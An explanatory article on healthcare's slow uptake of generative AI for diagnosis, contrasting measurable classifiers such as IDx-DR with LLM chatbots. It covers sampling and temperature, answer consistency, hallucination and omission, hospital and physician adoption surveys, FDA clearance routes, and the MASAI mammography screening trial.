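# Why healthcare has been slow to adopt generative AI: missing guarantees of correctness and the black-box problem

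## What do "no guarantee of correctness" and "black box" mean for generative AI in medicine?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and writes its answers piece by piece. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on LLMs. Many medical products are built on a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model, and the company selling the product usually did not build that model.

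Healthcare quickly adopted generative models for paperwork, such as drafting consultation notes, but has been slower to use them for diagnosis and treatment. People often give two reasons. The first is that nobody can guarantee in advance that a given medical answer will be correct. The second is that the models are black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how one leads to the other. These problems are often raised together, but they are separate, and fixing one may not help with the other.

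The difference is easier to see with a hypothetical patient, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes. At a routine visit, a staff member photographs her retinas, and software checks the pictures for disease. Weeks later, her chest starts to hurt, and she types her symptoms into a chatbot and asks what to do.

### The eye photograph

The software that checks her photographs is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a few fixed categories. Its only task is to determine whether she has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes can cause to the small blood vessels of the retina. IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that the US regulator allowed to work without a clinician also reading the images, has three possible outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, and image quality insufficient.

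Marking is easy with so few possible answers. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They marked its outputs against a reference standard, the best available determination of the true answer. Graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin set this standard using wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes, taken by certified photographers. The investigators had both a grade from the centre and a result from the classifier for 819 patients.

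| | More than mild disease, by the reference standard | No or mild disease, by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Classifier cleared | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a regression model that also corrects the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of extra patients likely to have the disease. The investigators had set the targets in advance, above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity, and the developers had locked the software before the study began. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports similar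 results from three studies of the same general kind for a newer classifier, with more than 1,200 patients.

The woman and her doctor have a measured rate of misses, against a known standard, in patients much like her. This doesn't prove that her own result is right, since 25 of the 581 people the classifier cleared in the trial had the disease. A correctness guarantee is a proof, or a stated statistical bound, that a system's output meets a defined standard of correctness. The trial supplied a modest statistical guarantee, with a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 81.8% to 91.2%. That guarantee holds only while the software, the cameras and the patients stay roughly as they were in the trial.

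### The chest pain

Her question about chest pain goes into a very different machine. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the procedure step by step. The model takes all the text so far, her question included, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

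$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software then picks one token and adds it to the text, a step called decoding. It repeats the whole computation for each following token until the answer ends.

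Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer service example with four candidate tokens. The arithmetic is the same for chest pain, so the example here uses their numbers with invented words. Suppose the answer so far reads "With this pain you should" and only four continuations are possible.

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
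| see | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| rest | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| ignore | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A decoder that always takes the top token would produce "call" every time. Because that method tends to give repetitive text, decoders often draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. At a temperature of 1, about one run in seven would continue with "rest". Every later token depends on that word, because it is now part of the model's input. An answer that starts with "call" will probably mention an ambulance, while one that starts with "rest" may well offer reassurance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens, whereas IDx-DR had three possible outputs.

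So the same question can get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the random draw, does not fully prevent this. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) compared three models at that setting and found that they differed markedly in how closely each reproduced its own output. One cause is that computers round long sums slightly differently depending on the order of the additions and on how many requests they process together.

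The randomness in a model's output matters less than it may seem, because the wording can change from run to run while the advice stays the same. In an early study, *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) gave the September 2023 version of GPT-4 the same simulated patients in five separate sessions. They described each patient by the seven yes-or-no items of the TIMI score, a standard chest-pain tally, and asked GPT-4 how much each item counted. Aspirin use in the past week raised the risk in four sessions and lowered it in the fifth. More recent models gave fairly steady answers in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, in which Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to twelve models, ten times each, with random sampling switched on. For the typical model, at least nine of the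 ten answers agreed in 82% of the cases.

The newest repeat test is closer to the woman's situation. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patients' questions about breathing and chest symptoms to three chatbots twice, some days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Xiao and colleagues rightly do not attribute the remaining differences to the random draw alone, because they used the public websites, where a company can change the model or its settings without users noticing.

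A model can also be consistent and still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which Gemma 2, a small model, answered 200 medical exam questions, each phrased five ways. On 77 of them (38.5%), it gave the same wrong answer all five times. On those questions, asking again as a check would have made a user more confident in a wrong answer. Larger models make fewer such errors, but their consistency does not guarantee correctness either.

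### What counts as a wrong answer

The eye classifier can be wrong in two ways, a miss or a false alarm, and the table has a cell for each. A generated paragraph about chest pain can name the right cause but give the wrong dose of aspirin and omit the warning sign that means the patient should go to hospital. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) likewise says that accuracy metrics suit predictive models, whereas the quality of generated text is partly subjective and depends on context.

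One of the most common faults is hallucination, in which a model presents as fact something that is false or has no support in its source. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that no definition is universally accepted, but it distinguishes two useful cases. Some content contradicts verifiable knowledge, as when a chatbot tells the woman that heart attacks always cause severe pain. Other content departs from the material the model received, as when a summary of her visit mentions a normal heart tracing although nobody took one. Asking again may expose hallucinations that change arbitrarily from run to run, but not those that come back the same every time.

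An omission is the opposite error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which examines discharge instructions, defines it as the absence of clinically important information that the reference text contained and that safe care required. An answer can therefore be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. The review *Large language models in healthcare* classifies serious omissions as hallucinations and notes that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) may do as much harm as inventing something. Keeping "omission" and "hallucination" separate is clearer, because a reader can at least check a false statement, while an omission leaves no statement to check.

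Researchers can build a reference standard for free text, but it takes more work. Xiao and colleagues had a panel of five clinicians write a marking scheme for each of the 150 questions before any chatbot answered them. Each scheme listed the points an answer had to contain, the warning signs it had to mention, the acceptable range of advice on how urgently to seek care, and the errors that could plausibly hurt someone. Two respiratory physicians then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled certain disagreements.

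The panel also excluded questions for which it could not establish a stable reference standard. That was sensible for a test, but patients still ask such questions, and sometimes medicine has no single right answer. When Chandak and colleagues gave their 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians, neither option won more than 70% of the votes in 24 of them. They chose hard cases on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice, but it does show that "correct" must be defined before anyone can guarantee it.

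### Two complaints, often run together

The National Academy of Medicine writes that the processes of generative AI are "often difficult to discern and monitor for accuracy and veracity", and calls this the black box issue. This description covers both the lack of guaranteed correctness and the difficulty of seeing how the model works. Users can check an output's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, without looking inside the model. Discerning the process means finding out why the model produced that output rather than another, which even a perfect exam score would not show.

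Doctors have long used treatments and tools that have one of these problems without the other. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades on the strength of clinical trials, though pharmacologists still argue over how it works. The HEART score, another tally for chest pain, is the opposite case. It adds up points for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors, and a blood marker of heart damage, so a doctor can do the sum by hand and see why the total came out as it did. A total of three or less means low risk, yet Heston and Lewis note that about 2% of people in that group have a heart attack, undergo a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, or die within roughly six weeks. The rule is fully transparent, but it is wrong for those patients. Researchers have at least measured that 2%, whereas a hospital could write an equally readable rule without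 knowing how often it fails.

Medical classifiers mostly resemble lithium, in that they can be tested without a full explanation of how they work. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible, even if not fully explainable or transparent". IDx-DR is less opaque than many, since it has separate detectors for the kinds of damage an eye doctor would look for and another algorithm that combines their results. But the trial would have produced the same table of counts even if no one could tell how the classifier reached its results.

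People make both complaints about LLMs that give open-ended advice. Nobody has stated a bound on how often an LLM's answers to questions like the woman's will be wrong, and there are technical reasons why a bound is hard to establish. Nobody can reliably say why the model gave particular advice, either. "Black box" is a slightly misleading name for this second problem, because the company that runs the model can inspect every number in the computation. The score of each token is a sum of products of these numbers, but there are a great many of them and they aren't labelled as symptoms or diagnoses. If the woman asks the chatbot for its reasons, it generates the reply token by token, just as it generated the advice. The reply may be a faithful explanation, which reports what actually produced the advice, or only a plausible story. People have long disputed whether clinicians need a faithful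 explanation once they know the error rate.

Randomness is another separate issue. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run is exactly repeatable if engineers fix the model, the text it receives, the decoding settings, the source of random numbers and the numerical conditions on the machine. The woman would then get identical advice every time she asked, but it could still be wrong, and she would still not know where it came from.

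She used the chatbot at home, where no regulator or doctor had a say. Within healthcare, several parties make decisions before a tool affects a patient. A regulator, which in the United States is the FDA, decides whether a company may market a product that counts as a medical device, and for what intended use, meaning what the maker says the device is for and for whom. A hospital decides whether to buy the tool, connect it to its records and test it on its own patients. A clinician decides whether to act on the output for a particular patient and, according to the National Academy of Medicine, most commonly carries the risk if harm follows. An insurer decides whether to pay for the tool's use.

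## Where has healthcare adopted generative AI, and where has it held back?

Healthcare has been slow to adopt generative AI for some tasks but not others. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025. It also notes that hospitals adopted it faster than they had electronic health records between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government offered large incentives to do so. The most common use was writing notes. At the start of 2026, only 17% of doctors in a national survey used AI of any kind to help with diagnosis.

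### What doctors use AI for

That second figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 1,692 US doctors took part in January and February. The association asked them which of 17 uses of AI they currently incorporated into their practice. The 1,342 doctors who answered that question mostly used AI for reading and writing.

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
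|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors' use of AI for research summaries tripled between the two surveys, while their use of it for assistive diagnosis rose by five percentage points. Doctors expected AI to help most with diagnostic ability and work efficiency, so a lack of interest doesn't seem to explain the smaller increase in diagnosis. Among those who considered a given use relevant to their practice, 45% expected to be using AI for diagnosis by the end of 2026, compared with 70% for research summaries.

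These figures cover all AI. A radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan could tick "assistive diagnosis" without using a generative model, so the share of these doctors using a generative model for diagnosis is probably below 17%. The top row of the table is also hard to classify as paperwork, because a doctor who asks for a summary of the standard of care may be about to choose a treatment, and an error in the summary could affect that choice.

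The American Medical Association's press release on this survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share of doctors who use AI in their practices at 81%. In the survey report, 72% of doctors incorporated at least one use. The 81% also includes the 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered, and the report labels the combined group "awareness or use".

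The lower number, 72%, is the better measure of use. It is also the right one to compare with the 38% recorded in 2023, because that year's questionnaire had no option for doctors who were uncertain. The increase is slightly less than the doubling in the press release's title, and a little of it may be due to the list of uses growing from 15 to 17 in 2026.

Even 72% may be too high for US doctors as a whole. Participation was voluntary, and doctors who are interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. The association also relied on doctors' own reports and did not check which tools their employers had installed. The ranking of the uses is probably more reliable than the percentages, since the same volunteers answered about every use.

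### Ambient scribes

The biggest success so far is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose the woman with diabetes sees her doctor about her chest pain. The scribe records their conversation and converts the speech to text, and a generative model turns that text into a draft note. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and files it in the patient's record.

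The California Assembly's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, calls work such as note-taking "clinical-adjacent". Note-taking is administrative, but it can affect care. If an AI scribe's draft gives the wrong dose of a patient's heart medicine and nobody corrects it, the next doctor may act on it. AI scribes do make mistakes, but the doctor checking the draft heard the conversation and can compare the draft with what they remember.

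Richwine and colleagues analysed a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. Their results cover 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. The survey separated generative AI from predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. Some of the uses were:

| Use | Kind of AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient documentation of consultations | Generative | 73% |
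| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | Generative | 45% |
| Writing messages to patients | Generative | 42% |
| Discharge summaries for patients | Generative | 34% |
| Patient-facing chatbot | Generative | 32% |
| Clinical decision support | Either | 54% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks or course | Predictive | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | Predictive | 55% |
| Recommending treatments | Predictive | 41% |

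Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The 54% figure for this use does not measure how much hospitals use generative models in clinical decisions, because a hospital with only a predictive tool could also report this use. The survey classed eight uses as generative, and none of them was diagnosis or the choice of treatment.

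Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% of hospitals using generative AI in 2025 as more than double the 2024 rate. This somewhat overstates the growth, because the 2024 figure of 31.5% counted only language models integrated with the hospital's electronic health record (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*), while the 2025 figure also included generative AI that ran separately from the record. The share of hospitals with integrated generative AI rose from 31.5% to 61%, just short of double. That was still more than hospitals had planned, since in 2024 another 24.7% intended to start within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%.

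A hospital can count as a user of AI even if most of its doctors never use it. While 73% of hospitals had ambient documentation, only 28% of the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. The figures aren't directly comparable, since many of those doctors work outside hospitals and the categories differ, but they suggest that many hospitals have ambient documentation that only some of their doctors use.

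The case for buying scribes is that they should save clinicians' time and so reduce burnout. Doctors largely share that hope. When the American Medical Association asked how AI might affect their wellbeing, 73% of those who answered chose a lighter administrative workload. However, neither survey measured hours or burnout before and after a scribe was introduced, so the uptake figures are weak evidence of how much time clinicians saved.

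### An assistant inside the patient record

A Belgian university hospital went further than a scribe and gave its staff a general assistant inside the patient record. Yuksel (2025) describes how the project grew from a small pilot to the whole hospital. The assistant used Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The hospital ran it on its own premises to keep patients' data inside its secure network and comply with European data protection law.

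The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation. When a clinician asks a question, the software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. The sources included the patient's structured data, clinical documents from the hospital and the region, and medical literature. A cardiologist could ask when a patient last had a heart scan and what it found, without opening years of letters one at a time. A correct answer isn't guaranteed, because the search can miss a document and the model can misread one, but the clinician can look up the original.

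In the pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties used the assistant for a month, 64% of them daily. They held 482 conversations with it, and more than 70% of the interactions were for summarising, finding information or drafting notes. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its staff, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, still mainly to find information and help with documentation.

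Those totals amount to modest use per person. The pilot physicians averaged about 17 conversations each in one month. After the wider launch, users averaged about 14 or 15 each over five months, or roughly three a month. Some users presumably joined late, so the true monthly rate was probably somewhat higher. Pilot participants also tend to be enthusiasts, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, most staff seem to have used the assistant only occasionally, for help with long records.

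Yuksel concludes that such systems can consistently help with finding information and writing documents. The steady use is reasonable evidence that clinicians found the assistant helpful, but weaker evidence that its answers were right, because a busy clinician may keep using a summary tool without noticing what it leaves out.

Voluntary feedback also fell after the pilot. Yuksel attributes this to routine use making people less likely to report, and recommends adding automated monitoring. That seems right, so a hospital shouldn't treat a drop in complaints as evidence of fewer errors.

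### What hospital technology chiefs accept and refuse

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Boston, uses generative AI but is cautious about expanding AI tools. In MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*, the system's chief health information officer, Rebecca Mishuris, named productivity tools and secure access to LLMs among its most useful applications of AI. The health system monitors how a tool performs in real use before extending it everywhere. In March 2026, its chief information and digital officer, Jane Moran, also described a careful approach in *Mass General Brigham's strategy is 'enabled by AI'* (Southwick, 2026), even as the health system was using AI more rapidly.

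Health systems were still cautious in the autumn. In September, five health system leaders, including Craig Kwiatkowski of Cedars-Sinai, expressed conditional trust in a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, the market-leading health record system (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*). In October, technology leaders including Mass General Brigham's chief information and digital officer and Reid Health's chief information officer told Bruce that they still refused some uses of AI (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*).

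Concern about errors is strongest when no person checks the output. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (2025) summarises a November 2025 national survey in which health system leaders considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes clinical settings, citing data accuracy and patient safety. They said AI was most effective when it supported clinicians. Carta Healthcare, a technology vendor, released the survey, so the results deserve some caution, but they are consistent with what hospitals have bought.

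Hospitals also turn tools down for reasons unrelated to accuracy or explainability. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, dropped its ambient scribe vendor during contract renegotiations because the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data, as its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, recounts in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A 25-member committee that included people from technology, clinical care, ethics and finance made the decision.

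Others will accept some failures. Kayser (2026) reported in *AI Chief* in November that Rohit Chandra, Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer, called today's technology "probably the most immature version that we're going to see". Chandra wants health systems to have room to experiment and to accept that some efforts will fail. A clumsy draft note is easier to accept than a missed heart attack.

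Philip Payne, chief health AI officer at BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine, objected on the same panel to treating AI as new. He sees a danger in ignoring decades of research, and in 2018 he was already citing software that identifies abnormal heart rhythms as a simple form of AI in clinics. His objection is fair for AI as a whole but applies less well to generative models, which most health systems did not seriously consider until late 2022.

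### Is healthcare really behind other industries?

Some investors think healthcare is adopting AI faster than other industries. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, reports that 22% of healthcare organisations had implemented AI tools built for healthcare, while 9% of companies in the wider economy had implemented AI. If the comparison were sound, healthcare's adoption rate would be more than twice that of the wider economy. Within healthcare, the rate was 27% for health systems, 18% for outpatient providers, and 14% for insurers and other payers.

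EMARKETER's *AI adoption in healthcare outpaces the overall US economy* (2025) shows that the two numbers come from different surveys. Menlo Ventures and the polling firm Morning Consult got the 22% by surveying more than 700 executives involved in AI decisions at healthcare providers, insurers, and drug and biotechnology companies. The 9% is the US Census Bureau's figure for American firms generally. An organisation with an executive making decisions about AI is already more likely to use it than a typical firm, which may be small and have no such executive.

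A fairer test puts the same question to every industry. Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector*, did this with the Census Bureau's own business survey, which asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. In 2025, up to May, the results were:

| Sector | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Information services | 23.2% |
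| Professional, scientific and technical services | 19.2% |
| Education | 15.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% |
| Health care | 8.3% |

Healthcare was behind all four of these sectors and close to the 9% that Menlo Ventures quotes for companies overall. Its use of AI was almost flat through 2023 and 2024 and began to rise around the start of 2025. Outpatient and ambulatory care gained the most, from 4.6% of firms in 2023 to 8.7% in 2025, while nursing and residential care reached only 4.5%.

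However, the Census Bureau withheld its estimates for hospitals, where the other surveys found the heaviest use, for reasons of confidentiality. Its figures also include many small practices and cover all AI, so they don't contradict the finding that 77% of hospitals use generative AI. Together, the surveys suggest that large hospitals moved quickly and that many smaller providers had barely started by the spring of 2025, but they don't support the claim that healthcare as a whole is ahead.

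### Which tasks moved quickly

Healthcare has adopted generative AI fastest where a clinician can check the output and a mistake usually does little harm. A doctor can compare an AI scribe's note with the conversation, and a nurse can reread a draft message before sending it. Clinicians can also check summaries, but this takes more effort because they have to go back to the patient's record to spot omissions.

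Diagnosis is different. A doctor who asks a model what is causing a patient's chest pain may be asking because the answer isn't obvious. To check the reply properly, the doctor has to work through the case again, which takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A doctor who accepts a wrong reply may send home a patient who is having a heart attack.

Doctors make a similar distinction about their patients' use of AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, most were comfortable with patients asking AI about medicines and their side effects, but 49% said they would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret pathology results. Patients would have little means of spotting an error in that interpretation.

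Patient-facing chatbots are one exception to this pattern. Nearly a third of hospitals had one in 2025, and a clinician is unlikely to read every reply before the patient does. Some of these chatbots may only book appointments, so the figure doesn't measure how much medical advice patients were getting. Research summaries are a more serious exception because they were the most common use among doctors and can influence treatment directly.

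Hospitals do use some AI in clinical decisions, and their reluctance is more specifically about using generative models for diagnosis and treatment. In the 2025 survey, 70% used predictive tools to estimate inpatients' risks or likely course, and 41% used them to recommend treatments. Hospitals have had predictive tools in various forms for decades. A risk score, like the eye classifier's result, is also easier to test than a page of advice.

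One would expect this pattern if the lack of a correctness guarantee were holding those models back, but it doesn't prove that explanation, because scribes also have other advantages. They mostly avoid review as medical devices, and they depend less on structured data from the patient record than predictive tools do, so a hospital can more easily buy one from an outside company.

Some hospitals are now adjusting their approval process to the risk of each use. Robert Eardley, chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, described approval tiers in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026* (2025). Lower-risk uses can go ahead quickly, and scrutiny increases with risk.

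## How did AI for medical images get into clinics?

AI was helping doctors read medical images long before it began drafting their notes. The FDA has allowed more than a thousand radiology products with AI onto the market, even though a mistake in reading an image can mean a missed cancer and many of the products reach their results in ways nobody can fully explain. The companies that made the diagnostic products mostly gave each one a narrow task and counted its errors.

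Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list as of September 2026. Radiology has 1,230 of them, or 76%, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI or runs on an LLM.

The FDA's list of AI medical devices is a rough guide to what is on sale. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA compiles it largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses some devices. An updated version of an old product can also count as a new entry.

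Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, give three plausible reasons for radiology's head start in AI. Hospitals adopted a common digital format for scans in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before most other specialties had anything similar. Companies that made scanners could add AI to machines they already sold. Reading an image also breaks down into well-defined tasks, such as finding a nodule or measuring a bleed. Lee and Youn's authorisation records can't show which reason mattered most. The well-defined tasks made it possible to measure how often the software is wrong.

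### How a company tests an image classifier

Suppose a company has built a classifier that looks for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, on a chest X-ray. The company begins by writing down the intended use, such as flagging suspected collapsed lungs in adults so that a radiologist looks at those X-rays first. This fixes the input as one X-ray and the output as either "suspected" or "not suspected".

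The company then needs X-rays that the classifier has never seen, with a reference standard for each. Three radiologists might read every image separately and decide the answer by majority vote. A CT scan from the same day would be better, because it shows small collapses that can be missed on an X-ray. For cancer, investigators often wait a year or two, since a tumour that everyone overlooked may become visible later.

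An AI's measured performance can depend heavily on the grading criteria it is compared against. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three specialists graded retinal photographs by two sets of criteria. The sensitivity of IDx-DR, the eye classifier, was 91% under one set and 68% under the other.

Before the test, the company freezes the software. The classifier computes a score for each X-ray, and the software flags those that score above a cut-off the company has chosen. A lower cut-off catches more collapsed lungs but causes more false alarms. The company has to fix the cut-off and the pass marks in advance so that it can't pick whichever cut-off looks best after seeing the results.

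In a standalone test, the classifier reads the images by itself and the investigators count its correct and incorrect results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the classifier flags 90 of those and 27 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 97%. Because only 100 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 83% to 94%.

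A hospital can't work out from these two rates alone how many flags will be false. If only one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, 10,000 X-rays would produce 90 correct flags and 297 false ones. About three flags in four would be wrong, even though the classifier performs as well as it did in the test.

A standalone test also leaves out the radiologist, who may ignore a correct flag or believe a wrong one. Companies therefore often run a reader study for software that assists clinicians in reading images. A group of clinicians reads the same images with and without the software, usually some weeks apart so that they forget the cases, and the investigators compare the two sets of readings.

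### What the IDx-DR trial established

The trial of IDx-DR published in 2018 was stricter than many tests of this kind, because it took place in ordinary clinics with new patients. Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no known retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. IDx, the company that makes the software, paid for the trial, so an outside firm prevented it from accessing the locked software and the results until the trial ended.

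Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. The main results cover 819 of them, because the reading centre could not supply a full grade for 40 and the software rejected the photographs of another 33 as too poor. Leaving people out can make a test look more accurate than it is, so Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a full grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%.

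The pass marks need some care, because the formal statistical test used lower bars than the trial's targets.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Bar in the formal test | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Specificity was well above both thresholds. The interval for sensitivity lies above 75% but includes 85%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. A doctor could reasonably expect the software to miss between 9 and 18 of every 100 people with the disease.

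Most of those misses would be less urgent cases. Of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, the software flagged 37.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in an earlier laboratory study, about ten points higher than in the clinics. In the laboratory study, experts had set the reference standard from the same photographs that the software analysed. In the trial, the graders used separate, better pictures and could see damage that was invisible in the software's images. A company that tests its software only on archived images may get a higher sensitivity figure than a clinical trial would give.

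Based on the trial, the FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for patients who closely matched those in the study. Healthcare providers may use it to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. A clinician does not also have to read the images.

The authorisation doesn't cover other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. Missing the other six isn't a failure under its intended use, but a clear result doesn't mean that a patient with diabetes has healthy eyes.

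### Predicates and the 510(k) route

IDx-DR was the first of its kind, so it went through De Novo authorisation, the US route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent. The company had to show that the device was safe and effective in its own right. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, other companies can use that device as a predicate, a device already on the market to which they compare their own.

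A company can then apply for 510(k) clearance by showing that its device has the same intended use as the predicate. The technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Mesko's figures for September 2026 show that nearly every AI device has taken this route.

| Route to market | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
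| De Novo authorisation | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval, for high-risk devices | 21 | 1.3% |

A second collapsed-lung detector is fairly simple to compare with the first, its predicate, because both answer the same yes-or-no question. The company can measure the new detector's sensitivity and specificity on similar X-rays and compare them with the predicate's. It doesn't have to show that patients recover faster or live longer. A third company can then use the second detector as its predicate, and so on.

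Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) object in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence can pass down such a chain. If nobody tested the first device properly, showing that a later one is equivalent to it proves little. Clearance also doesn't oblige insurers to pay for a device's use.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Accuracy on a set of images doesn't guarantee that AI will improve a screening programme. Swedish researchers tested whether it does in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

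In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial tested a new way of working with AI and provides little evidence of how Transpara would perform alone.

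The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and a rise would have suggested that the single readings were missing tumours.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
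| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that goal. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* goes further and reports fewer missed cancers, based on 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without. The counts are correct, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11, and the data are also compatible with a small increase.

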